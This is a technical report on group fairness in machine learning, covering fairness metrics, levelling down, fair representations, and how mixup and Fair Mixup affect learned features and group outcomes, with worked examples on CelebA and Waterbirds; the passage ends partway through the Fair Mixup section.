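# Mixup and contrastive learning for fair representations: effects on features and on outcomes for groups

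## Group fairness and what a fair representation is

In machine learning, group fairness means that a model's predictions or errors are similar for different groups of people, such as women and men or younger and older patients. A fair representation is a description of each person that keeps what a prediction task needs and holds little information about the person's group. This report covers two of the many ways to train models to produce such representations. Mixup trains a model on weighted averages of pairs of examples. Contrastive learning trains a model to represent some pairs of examples similarly and other pairs differently. Both were developed for general use rather than for fairness, and evaluating them as fairness methods requires some care in choosing what to measure.

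CelebA is a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "male" and "wavy hair". Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, trained a neural network to tell from a photograph whether a person has wavy hair. Wavy hair is the target label, the outcome the model should predict. Sex is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic across which they compared results. The women form one group and the men another, and the women with wavy hair form a subgroup.

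The network consists of an encoder and a much smaller classifier head. The encoder, here the standard image network ResNet-18, turns each photograph into a vector of 512 numbers. That vector is the representation, and its components are the features. The classifier head turns the vector into a score between 0 and 1, and the system predicts "wavy" when the score passes a threshold, usually 0.5.

Tan and colleagues first used ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises average error without regard to groups. After a long search for good settings, the classifier was right on 86.57% of test photographs, with accuracy of 83.76% for one sex and 6.76 percentage points higher for the other. The network never received a person's sex as an input, but it could infer sex from facial features. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*,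 call such features redundant encodings. Because of them, deleting the sensitive attribute from the data does little for fairness.

### Measuring the gap

A difference in accuracy is only one way a classifier can treat groups unequally. The invented counts below, for a wavy-hair classifier tested on 1,000 people of each sex, are enough to compute the usual fairness measures by hand.

| | Women | Men |
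|---|---|---|
| People with wavy hair | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, predicted wavy | 450 | 120 |
| People without wavy hair | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, predicted wavy | 100 | 40 |

The base rate, the share of a group whose target label is positive, is 50% for women and 20% for men. Write $Y$ for the true label, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction (1 for wavy, 0 for not) and $A$ for the group. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in how often the classifier predicts the positive outcome:

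$$\Delta_{DP} = \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)\right|$$

Here the classifier predicts "wavy" for 550 of the women (55%) and 160 of the men (16%). The gap is 39 percentage points and doesn't depend on the true labels.

The equalized odds gap makes the same comparison among people who share a true label $y$, which gives two differences:

$$\Delta_{y} = \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y)\right|, \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

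Among people with wavy hair the classifier gets 90% of women right and 60% of men, a difference of 30 points. Among the rest it wrongly predicts "wavy" for 20% of women and 5% of men, a difference of 15. Papers combine the two numbers in different ways. Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, add them, which gives 45 points, and Tan and colleagues average them, which gives 22.5. (Equal opportunity, a looser condition that Hardt and colleagues also defined, looks only at people whose true label is positive.)

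Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over groups:

$$\min_{a}\, P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=a)$$

The classifier is right about 850 women and 880 men, so the lowest group accuracy is 85%, for women. Many studies instead take the minimum over subgroups, which here is 60%, the accuracy for men with wavy hair, even though men have the higher overall accuracy. The literature uses the same name for both measures, so it matters which one a study computes.

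These measures can conflict. A perfect classifier would have no equalized odds gap, but its demographic parity gap would be 30 points, the difference in base rates. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity because it rules out the perfect classifier whenever the groups' base rates differ. They add that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another at the same rate. This can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on one group.

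The case for demographic parity is that the labels may be biased. Equalized odds assumes the recorded labels are correct. If past managers turned down capable women, the records mark those women as unsuitable, and a classifier that copies the records exactly has an equalized odds gap of zero. Hiring and lending records may well have this kind of bias, but there is little reason to suspect it in the wavy-hair labels.

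Chuang and Mroueh compare groups' average scores, whereas others compare yes-or-no predictions. They point out that groups with equal average scores can still be accepted at different rates. For example, if 60% of one group score 1 and the rest 0, while everyone in the other group scores 0.6, the gap in averages is zero, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts 60% of the first group and all of the second. Papers also differ in whether they print the gap, where lower is fairer, or 100 minus the gap, where higher is fairer. Tan and colleagues print the latter, so their demographic parity score of 67.20 for the wavy-hair classifier is a gap of 32.80 points, and their equalized odds score of 81.91 is a gap of 18.09. This report gives all such results as gaps.

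### The datasets that recur

The Adult dataset describes more than 40,000 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, usually with sex as the sensitive attribute.

Its successor, folktables, draws similar tasks from the Census Bureau's more recent American Community Survey.

CelebA serves for several tasks besides wavy hair, including smiling, blond hair and (more dubiously) attractiveness, nearly always with sex as the sensitive attribute.

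UTKFace has more than 20,000 face images labeled by age, sex and ethnicity. Tan and colleagues have the model predict sex, and they compare its results for white people with those for everyone else.

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird images in which the background, water or land, stands in for the sensitive attribute. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often over water and land. Tan and colleagues advise caution with Waterbirds because many methods that raised both accuracy and fairness on it struggled to do the same on data about people.

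### Where gaps come from

Some groups or subgroups have very few training examples, and a classifier can do poorly on them even when its average accuracy is high. Sagawa and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Its average test accuracy was 94.8%, but its accuracy was only 41.1% on blond men, the smallest subgroup, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. It classified at least 99.9% of every subgroup correctly in training, so it had fitted the rare examples but generalised poorly to new ones. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) also reports that the rarest CelebA subgroup in training usually has the lowest test accuracy.

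Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, explain why this should be so for large image models. They split each group's expected error into noise in the labels, bias (a systematic failure to fit the data) and variance (error that comes from having trained on one particular sample). A large network fits its training images almost perfectly, so the bias is close to zero, and the usual image datasets record only one label per picture, so the noise term vanishes too. What remains of the gap in error is approximately

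$$\left|V_A - V_B\right|$$

the difference between the two groups' variances. Variance typically falls as a group's examples grow in number and variety. The argument has an awkward consequence for fairness methods. A penalty on unequal errors that looks only at the training set has almost nothing to correct, because the errors there are already near zero for everybody. The same reasoning does not cover demographic parity, since a model that fits every training label still reproduces the difference in base rates.

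Correlation between group and label is another source of accuracy gaps between groups. If most waterbirds appear over water, the background is a useful clue on average but misleading for a waterbird in a forest. In the tests by Sagawa and colleagues, ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst subgroup. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) varied the strength of the correlation across six versions of each dataset. As the correlation grew, ordinary training's worst-subgroup accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 84.4% to 30.3%, and the mean fell from 93.1% to 66.8%. On CelebA, worst-subgroup accuracy fell from 62.2% to 40.0% while the mean stayed near 93%, so the average alone would not have revealed the decline.

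Scarcity and correlation are hard to separate in practice. A strong correlation between water and waterbirds means that few waterbirds appear on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images in the Waterbirds dataset show a waterbird on land. For this reason, Tan and colleagues do not attribute each dataset's gaps to a single cause.

Different base rates produce a demographic parity gap even in a model that makes no mistakes. Chuang and Mroueh report that men make up 18.36% of CelebA's wavy-haired examples. According to Tan and colleagues, about 42% of all the pictures show men and about 32% show wavy hair, though their table swaps the labels on those two figures. These numbers put the base rate of wavy hair near 14% for men and 45% for women. A perfect classifier would therefore have a demographic parity gap of about 31 points. The carefully tuned classifier had a gap of 32.8 points, almost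 all of which was already in the labels. Its 18-point equalized odds gap was not in the labels, so better training might remove it without reducing accuracy.

Data quality also matters. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, mention pulse oximeters, which overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin. A model trained on such readings inherits the error, however many patients the data include.

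### Levelling down

Changing the predictions for either group can close a gap between them. Suppose the men's predictions in the table stay the same, but the classifier gets worse for women, finding only 300 of the 500 with wavy hair and wrongly flagging 25 of those without it. Both equalized odds differences are then zero, but women's accuracy has dropped from 85% to 77.5% and no man is better off.

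Levelling down means closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group's results worse without improving the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of an imaginary lung cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. A developer can first adjust the system to catch more cancers in Black patients, though this causes some false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can then relabel some white patients from high risk to low risk until the system misses cancers at the same rate in both groups, but this relabelling detects no additional cancers and causes some in white patients to be missed.

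They trace the problem to the fairness definitions, which require two numbers to be equal but don't specify how high they should be. Developers then pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing decisions in the cases the classifier is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such cases, so the better-off group loses while the other gains. Some of that loss may be justified by the gain. They object to losses that don't help the worse-off group, and they see no harm in using gaps as a warning sign.

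Zietlow and colleagues trained a series of large image classifiers on CelebA with increasingly strong fairness penalties. As the equalized odds gap shrank, accuracy fell even for the worst-performing group. A small gap does not rule this out, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, or guesses at random, has a gap of zero. Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-performing group, which does not improve when a method lowers accuracy for everyone.

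### What a fair representation is for

Most of the corrections described so far act on a finished prediction. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) proposed acting earlier, on the features. In its setup, an impartial party turns personal data into a representation, and a vendor builds any classifier on top of it. If the representation keeps the useful information about each person but hides their group, the vendor can optimize for accuracy alone and still treat the groups alike.

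Their method describes each person by a set of probabilities of belonging to each of $K$ prototypes, which are learned reference points in the data. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the difference between groups in average membership of each prototype, the error in reconstructing the original data, and the error in predicting the target label. The link to fair outcomes takes one line of algebra. Suppose prototype $k$ contributes a weight $w_k$ to the prediction and $\bar{M}_k$ is a group's average membership of it. The group's average prediction is then

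$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{M}_k\, w_k$$

If the two groups have the same $\bar{M}_k$ for every prototype, their average predictions are equal whatever weights the vendor chooses, so the demographic parity gap is zero.

To check whether the representation still contained group information, Zemel and colleagues trained a predictor to recover the group from it, a test now usually called a probe. On all three of their datasets, the probe's accuracy fell much closer to 50%, the level of random guessing. They also took features learned for predicting income on the Adult dataset and used them to predict age. Compared with a predictor using the raw data, accuracy was less than 7% lower, and the difference between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions was more than 97% lower.

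Much of the appeal of a fair representation is that it can serve several tasks. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the goal as data that other parties could in principle use without any risk of disparate outcomes, but notes that the benefit depends critically on how thoroughly the link to the sensitive attribute has been removed. Features with less group information do not always give more equal results.

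Before mixup and contrastive learning were used for fairness, the usual way to remove that link was adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict the group from the representation while the encoder learns features that make the prediction fail. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) extended a 2016 proposal by Edwards and Storkey, with a separate training objective for each fairness measure.

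## How mixup works and what it does to features

Zhang and colleagues introduced mixup in 2017 as a form of data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered versions of its examples. Most augmentations alter one picture at a time, such as by cropping it or shifting its colours, and keep its label. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportions.

### The mixup rule

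For each blend, the training program picks two examples at random, $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, and a random weight $t$ between 0 and 1. The network then trains on

$$\tilde{x} = t\,x_i + (1-t)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = t\,y_i + (1-t)\,y_j$$

The mixing weight is drawn from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, which is symmetric around one half. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the examples blend. When $\alpha$ is well below 1, most weights fall near 0 or 1, so the blend looks much like one of the originals. Setting $\alpha = 1$ makes all weights equally likely and is a common default, according to Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024), in *Pushing Boundaries*. Values above 1 favour even blends. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, use $\alpha = 2$.

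Take two tiny "photographs" of three pixels each. The first shows wavy hair (label 1) and has pixel brightnesses (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The second shows straight hair (label 0) and has brightnesses (0.6, 0.4, 0.1). If $t = 0.7$, the first pixel of the blend is $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.32$, the whole blend is (0.32, 0.68, 0.38), and its label is 0.7. The usual classification loss for a predicted probability $p$ of wavy hair is now

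$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

With a blended label of 0.7, the cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network outputs 0.7, and it rises to 1.39 when the network outputs 0.99. With an unblended label of 1, the loss would keep falling as the output approached 1.

Mixup's rule does not use group membership. If one photograph shows a woman and the other a man, the network trains on an image that is 70% one and 30% the other, and the label describes only the hair.

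### Mixing hidden features

A drawback of mixup, according to Chuang and Mroueh, is that the blends may not lie on the natural data manifold, meaning the set of inputs that could actually occur. A weighted average of two face photographs looks like a double exposure. In a table such as the Adult census data, a weighted average of two rows might describe someone who is 70% married.

Manifold mixup, which Verma and colleagues proposed in 2019, does the averaging partway through the network instead. Split the network into an early part $g$, which turns an input into hidden features, and a later part $h$, which turns those features into a prediction. The network then learns to make

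$$h\big(t\,g(x_i) + (1-t)\,g(x_j)\big)$$

match the blended label $\tilde{y}$. Chuang and Mroueh cite earlier work in which a straight line between two hidden vectors corresponds to a smooth and meaningful change in the input, such as one face gradually turning into another. The price is one more setting to choose. As El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *Mixup Regularization*, note, someone has to decide at which layer to mix. If $g$ is the entire encoder, the averaging happens in the representation itself, and only the classifier head sees the blends.

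Ordinary mixup may produce some of the same behaviour without that choice. Fisher and colleagues blended pairs of training images at various weights and followed each blend through the layers of a vision transformer, a type of image network. The earlier layers already seemed to arrange the blends much as manifold mixup would. They plotted only two pairs of images, so this is weak evidence.

### What mixup does to the learned features

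Training on blends pushes the network towards

$$f\big(t\,x_i + (1-t)\,x_j\big) \approx t\,f(x_i) + (1-t)\,f(x_j)$$

so its predictions should change at a steady rate along the line between any two training examples. Zhang and colleagues credited mixup's success to this near-linear behaviour, which favours simple decision boundaries.

That explanation is probably incomplete. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, trained two image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used different weights for the inputs and the labels. In one version they drew the two weights independently, and in another they fixed them at 0.7 for the images and 0.8 for the labels. These versions did about as well as standard mixup, or better, and all of them clearly beat ordinary training. Exact proportionality between image and label therefore isn't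 necessary. (Both weights always stayed at or above one half, so the picture that dominated the blend also dominated its label.)

When ordinary training continues for long enough, networks tend towards neural collapse, in which the last-layer features of each class gather around a single point and the points for different classes sit at equal angles from one another. Fisher and colleagues trained two kinds of network with mixup on three image datasets and plotted the last-layer features of the blended training images. Blends of two images from the same class gathered at that class's point, whatever the value of $t$. Blends of images from different classes formed narrow channels along the decision boundary, with the most even blends near the middle. The features lay on straight lines between the class points only when they replaced the usual loss with squared error.

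A theorem in the same paper derives a similar arrangement under the strong assumptions that the features can take any value, with no network producing them, and that the classifier's weights already have the equal-angle arrangement. The predicted channels form a hexagon, which doesn't quite match the measured channels for two of the three datasets.

This arrangement would put a blend of a wavy-haired woman and a wavy-haired man at the same point as either picture alone. Neural collapse would also bring both people's training pictures to one point under ordinary training, so the arrangement doesn't by itself show that mixup makes the representation fairer. The accuracy gaps described in the previous section appeared on new pictures, but Fisher and colleagues plotted only training data.

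### Lower confidence and the gap in average scores

The channels help explain why mixup makes networks less confident. Near the middle of a channel, the network predicts probabilities close to one half. It is also more likely to be wrong there, since a small disturbance can push an example across the boundary. Fisher and colleagues argue that this is why mixup improves calibration, the match between a network's predicted probabilities and how often it is right.

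Lower confidence can shrink a measured fairness gap without changing any decision. The invented classifier described earlier predicted wavy hair for 55% of women and 16% of men. If its scores are all exactly 0 or 1, the gap in average scores is 39 points. If a less confident version makes the same decisions with scores of 0.1 and 0.9, the women's average becomes 0.54 and the men's 0.228, so the gap falls to 31.2 points. A study that trains with mixup and measures the demographic parity gap on average scores, as Chuang and Mroueh do, should therefore also check the gap in decisions.

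### Rare features

Zou and colleagues offer the most encouraging theory for groups with few examples. In their artificial data, every example is a set of patches, one of which holds a feature that reveals the class. Most examples carry a common feature, and a small share $\rho$ carry a rare one. They illustrate this with cow pictures in which most cows are brown and a few are black. The other patches hold random noise and faint traces of both classes' common features.

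In ordinary training, the network learns the common features quickly. It then has to fit the rare examples, and it memorises the noise in each one because that noise gives a stronger training signal than the rare feature. The memorised noise doesn't help on new rare examples, so faint traces of common features determine the prediction, which is wrong nearly half the time. Zou and colleagues prove that the test error is then at least $\rho/2.01$.

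Mixup changes this because many blends contain a patch that is part common feature and part rare feature. An update that strengthens the network's response to the common feature also strengthens its response to the rare one, and the test error falls almost to zero. Most of the benefit comes early in training, and in experiments, turning mixup off partway through gave results similar to or better than using it throughout.

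The proof is for a two-layer network with a simplified activation function and a fixed mixing weight. It assumes that $\rho$ is proportional to $n^{-3/4}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so a dataset of 10,000 would have about ten rare examples. The more important restriction for fairness is that the rare and common features are both genuine signs of the class, and the test data have the same makeup as the training data. The model has no misleading features like the backgrounds in Waterbirds. The result therefore applies to scarcity, and correlation between group and label needs a separate analysis.

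Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* that mixup pushes a network towards features that still work in noisy pictures, because it weakens each picture's own features and adds the other picture's features as noise. In their model, each class has two features, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft, and most pictures show both. Ordinary training learns only one of them, so the network fails on the few pictures that show only the other. Augmentations that remove part of a picture, such as random crops, push the network to learn both. They prove these results for a three-layer network.

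In one theory, mixup teaches the model neglected features, and in the other it makes features more robust. The theories differ partly because they assume different data. Zou and colleagues assume that no picture contains both the rare and the common features at full strength until mixing combines them, whereas Li and colleagues assume that most pictures contain both features from the start. Real photographs of people could resemble either kind of data.

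### Why random mixing leaves the group-label correlation alone

A short calculation shows that mixing random pairs of people doesn't weaken the link between group and label, even though some pairs combine people from different groups.

Let $A$ be the group and $Y$ the label of one example, both coded as 0 or 1, and let $A'$ and $Y'$ be the group and label of an independently drawn partner. For a fixed weight $t$, the blend has group value $\tilde{A} = tA + (1-t)A'$ and label $\tilde{Y} = tY + (1-t)Y'$. Expanding the covariance gives four terms:

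$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde{A},\tilde{Y}) = t^2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,Y) + (1-t)^2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A',Y') + t(1-t)\big[\mathrm{Cov}(A,Y') + \mathrm{Cov}(A',Y)\big]$$

The bracket is zero because the two examples are independent. The two remaining covariances are equal because both examples come from the same data. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde{A},\tilde{Y}) = \big[t^2 + (1-t)^2\big]\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,Y)$$

The same steps show that mixing multiplies the variance of the group and the variance of the label by $s = t^2 + (1-t)^2$. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so $s$ cancels:

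$$\mathrm{Corr}(\tilde{A},\tilde{Y}) = \frac{s\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,Y)}{\sqrt{s\,\mathrm{Var}(A)\; s\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}} = \mathrm{Corr}(A,Y)$$

Suppose half the birds in a dataset are waterbirds, half the backgrounds are water, and bird and background match in 95% of pictures. Bird type and background each have a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.225, so their correlation is 0.9. Blending with $t = 0.7$ multiplies the variances and the covariance by $s = 0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. The variances fall to 0.145 and the covariance to 0.1305, so the correlation is still 0.9. It also stays at 0.9 if $t$ varies from blend to blend, because the average group and the average label are the same for every $t$. The variances and covariance are then multiplied by the average of $s$, which is two thirds for $\alpha = 1$.

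Blending spreads the unusual pictures across more training examples. In this example, 5% of the originals show a bird that doesn't match its background, while nearly 10% of random pairs include at least one such picture. But each picture makes up only part of its blend, so mismatched pictures still supply 5% of the training material on average.

Correlation measures only linear association, so a deep network could still learn something different from the blends. But for a simple linear predictor, the best slope is the covariance divided by the variance, and $s$ cancels there too.

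The factor $s$ can matter once training includes weight decay, a common penalty that pulls parameters towards zero. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse when models drop or keep misleading features. In their simplest model a feature's weight is the product of two trained parameters, a minimal stand-in for a two-layer network, and training uses squared error. For a feature $X$ and label $Y$, with penalty strength $\mu$ and no other fairness or robustness term, the size of the feature's final weight is

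$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\big(|E[XY]| - \mu,\; 0\big)}{E[X^2]}$$

If $X$ and $Y$ both average zero, mixing random pairs would multiply both $E[XY]$ and $E[X^2]$ in this formula by $s$, by the same steps as for the covariance. The $s$ then cancels, but $\mu$ becomes $\mu/s$, so mixup would have the same effect on the final weight in such a model as stronger weight decay.

This could make reliance on group information worse. For example, a model might have two uncorrelated features, each with variance 1. One reflects the person's group and has $E[XY] = 0.6$. The other is a real sign of the outcome and has $E[XY] = 0.25$. With $\mu = 0.2$, ordinary training gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.05. Mixup with $\alpha = 1$ raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3, which reduces the group feature's weight to 0.3 and removes the outcome feature. If the strengths were reversed, mixup would remove the group feature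 instead. In either case, a developer could undo the effect by reducing weight decay by a third.

Teney and colleagues found that plain mixup gave lower worst-subgroup accuracy than ordinary training over nine repeated runs on Waterbirds, which is consistent with the derivation. Fairness methods based on mixup therefore also penalise changes in the prediction along the path from one group to the other, or choose which examples to pair.

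### Uneven effects across classes

Augmentation usually raises average accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on some classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained a standard network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Adding random crops raised the average, but accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%. The harm carried over when they reused the network's frozen features to classify species in another dataset, where accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30%.

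Their explanation is that the same crop can leave one class recognisable but not another. Some objects are recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others start to become unrecognisable once about half of it is gone. Turning off cropping only for the harmed classes did not undo the harm. Weight decay and dropout (randomly silencing parts of the network during training) also had uneven effects across classes, even though neither changes the pictures. These experiments did not test mixup, which the paper mentions only as an example of a method that adjusts the label along with the input.

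Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that poor labels had exaggerated the harm from cropping. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one class, but the original labels allow only one. When the researchers counted any plausible class as correct, the number of classes that lost more than four points of accuracy fell from 83 to 37. Some of the remaining harm came from crops of other classes. A tight crop of a car can show little but a wheel, so the network learns to label pictures of wheels as cars. Weakening the crops on the car pictures therefore helps, but not cropping the wheel pictures doesn't.

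They also ran a small test of mixup itself on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Average accuracy went from 78.11% to 78.53%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs, and some classes did worse. The confusions that increased were mostly between closely related classes.

Lee, Lee and Kim (2023) ran a larger test in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*. On CIFAR-100, mixup raised one network's average accuracy from 78.89% to 80.38%. Accuracy rose for 76 classes and fell for 24. Beetles gained 7.33 points and dolphins lost 6.67. On ImageNet, the average rose from 76.89% to 77.75%, but accuracy fell for 332 of the 1,000 classes. Chance probably accounts for some of these losses, since results for certain classes varied widely between runs. However, Lee and colleagues averaged at least five runs per setting, and the pattern recurred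 in all four networks they tried on CIFAR-100.

In the same 100-class network, average confidence also fell more for the harmed classes (by 0.211) than for the rest (by 0.185). Lee and colleagues blended ImageNet pictures at increasing strength and tested a network that had never trained on blends. In most cases, it stopped recognizing the harmed classes at a lower blending strength, which suggests that some objects stay recognizable under stronger blending than others.

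Their simple remedy is to leave a random share of the training examples unmixed. With 40% unmixed, the number of harmed classes in that network fell from 24 to 18, their average accuracy loss fell from 2.22 points to 1.52, and overall accuracy rose slightly to 80.71%.

These studies all compare classes of objects, not groups of people. But if mixup affects classes unevenly, it can still create an accuracy gap between groups whose base rates differ. Suppose mixup lowers a wavy-hair classifier's accuracy by 6 points on wavy-haired people and raises it by 2 points on everyone else, and that both effects are the same for women and men. In the earlier example, where 50% of women and 20% of men have wavy hair, accuracy would fall by 2 points for women and rise by 0.4 points for men.

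## Fair Mixup: penalising changes in prediction between groups

Ordinary mixup ignores group membership, so it doesn't specifically encourage a model to treat groups alike. Fair Mixup (Chuang and Mroueh, 2021) blends examples from one group with examples from the other and penalises the model if its average prediction changes as the blend moves from the first group to the second. Chuang and Mroueh designed it to improve on the simpler method of adding the fairness gap itself to the training loss.

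### The gap penalty and its weakness

Write $f(x)$ for the model's score for person $x$, $P_0$ and $P_1$ for the two groups, and $\bar f_0$ and $\bar f_1$ for the groups' average scores. The gap penalty changes the training objective to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \lambda\,\big|\bar f_0 - \bar f_1\big|$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the demographic parity gap in average scores, weighted by $\lambda$. Chuang and Mroueh call this method gap regularisation, or GapReg, and it appears as DiffDP in some later comparisons. The method uses average scores because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes gradually with the model's weights. The share of people above a threshold stays constant until somebody crosses the threshold, then jumps.

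Training shrinks the gap between groups in the training sample, but the gap may be larger among new people. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) proposed using one procedure to fit the model's parameters on a training set and another to enforce the constraint on a separate validation set. Chuang and Mroueh acknowledge that such two-player methods have theoretical guarantees but think they could be hard to scale to complex models.

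Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people with criminal records will reoffend. Ordinary training and three fairness penalties all produced noticeably different gaps on training and new data, especially when training data were scarce. With the gap penalty and sex as the sensitive attribute, the test gap fell from 0.056 with 250 people in the training data to 0.026 with 2,500.

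They also proved an upper limit on how much the gap can grow between training data and new data. The limit is lower when the trained model depends less on the particular people in its training set. It also depends on the group sizes $n_0$ and $n_1$ through the sum

$$\frac{1}{n_0+2} + \frac{1}{n_1+2}$$

which is smallest when the groups are equal. For 1,000 people the sum is 0.0040 with 500 in each group and 0.0109 with 900 and 100, so the limit is about 2.7 times as high in the unbalanced case, other things being equal. This suggested a cheap improvement, which was to fill half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 training examples, balancing cut the gap penalty's test gap from 0.026 to 0.003. With 250 examples it helped less, from 0.056 to 0.042.

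*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) derives a similar condition. A gap measured on training data carries over to the population if the model retains little information about the groups and inputs of the people in that data, relative to their number. Limiting only what it retains about their groups is not enough. Repeatedly checking the same data to choose among saved versions of a model also counts towards this limit on retained information.

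### The path from one group to the other

Fair Mixup tries to make the penalty harder to satisfy by fitting particular training examples. Take a person $x_0$ from group 0 and a person $x_1$ from group 1, and blend them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

At $t=0$ the blend is the person from group 0, and at $t=1$ it is the person from group 1. (Some of the paper's formulas run the other way, which makes no difference to the penalty.) The average score over all such pairs is

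$$\mu(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim P_0,\,x_1\sim P_1}\, f(x_t)$$

Since $\mu(0)$ is group 0's average score and $\mu(1)$ is group 1's, the demographic parity gap is the net change in $\mu$ along the path. The fundamental theorem of calculus turns this into an integral of the slope:

$$\Delta_{DP} = \big|\mu(1)-\mu(0)\big| = \left|\int_0^1 \mu'(t)\,dt\right|$$

Fair Mixup penalises the total change instead, by taking the absolute value before integrating:

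$$R = \int_0^1 \big|\mu'(t)\big|\,dt$$

In the net change, a fall cancels an earlier rise, but the total change includes both. The total change is therefore at least as large as the gap, so reducing it to nearly zero also brings the gap close to zero.

Suppose the average score is 0.5 for group 0, rises steadily to 0.8 halfway along the path, and falls steadily back to 0.5 for group 1. The gap between the groups is zero, so the gap penalty is zero. Fair Mixup would penalise this model heavily because the slope is 0.6 in the first half and −0.6 in the second, which gives a total change of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

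Chuang and Mroueh reason that if a model ignores the sensitive attribute, its average prediction should hardly change along the path between the groups, even at the halfway point, where the blends are not real people. If the average prediction rises midway and then falls back, the model is responding to differences between the groups, and the gap between their average predictions is zero only because the two changes cancel. They may not cancel as neatly in a new sample. This is an intuition, and the paper leaves to future work a formal estimate of how well fairness constraints generalise.

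The two penalties have the same value unless the average score $\mu$ both rises and falls along the path. If it only rises or only falls, the total change equals the gap.

### Computing the penalty

Applying the chain rule to $f(x_t)$ gives the form that the training program uses:

$$R = \int_0^1 \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim P_0,\,x_1\sim P_1}\big[\nabla f(x_t)\cdot(x_1-x_0)\big]\Big|\,dt$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x_t)$ gives the rate at which the score changes with each input feature at the blend, and $x_1-x_0$ is the direction towards the person from group 1. For example, if the gradient over two input features is (0.4, −0.1) and the difference is (1, 2), the slope is 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

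Fair Mixup averages the slope over pairs before taking the absolute value. If the slope is 0.2 for half the pairs and −0.2 for the other half, the average is zero and there is no penalty. The score can therefore change a lot between a particular woman and a particular man, as long as such changes cancel out across pairs.

For equalized odds, the pairs must share a true label. The program blends wavy-haired women with wavy-haired men and straight-haired women with straight-haired men, and it adds the two penalties:

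$$R_{EO} = \sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} \int_0^1 \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim P_0^y,\,x_1\sim P_1^y}\big[\nabla f(x_t)\cdot(x_1-x_0)\big]\Big|\,dt$$

Here $P_a^y$ is the subgroup with group $a$ and label $y$. Differences in base rates between groups no longer add to the penalty, because it compares only people with the same label. The same construction works for any measure that compares groups' averages, such as the gap in error rates.

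The manifold version blends hidden features instead of inputs. With $g$ as the early part of the network and $h$ as the rest, as before, let $z_t = (1-t)\,g(x_0) + t\,g(x_1)$. The penalty becomes

$$R_{\text{manifold}} = \int_0^1 \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla h(z_t)\cdot\big(g(x_1)-g(x_0)\big)\big]\Big|\,dt$$

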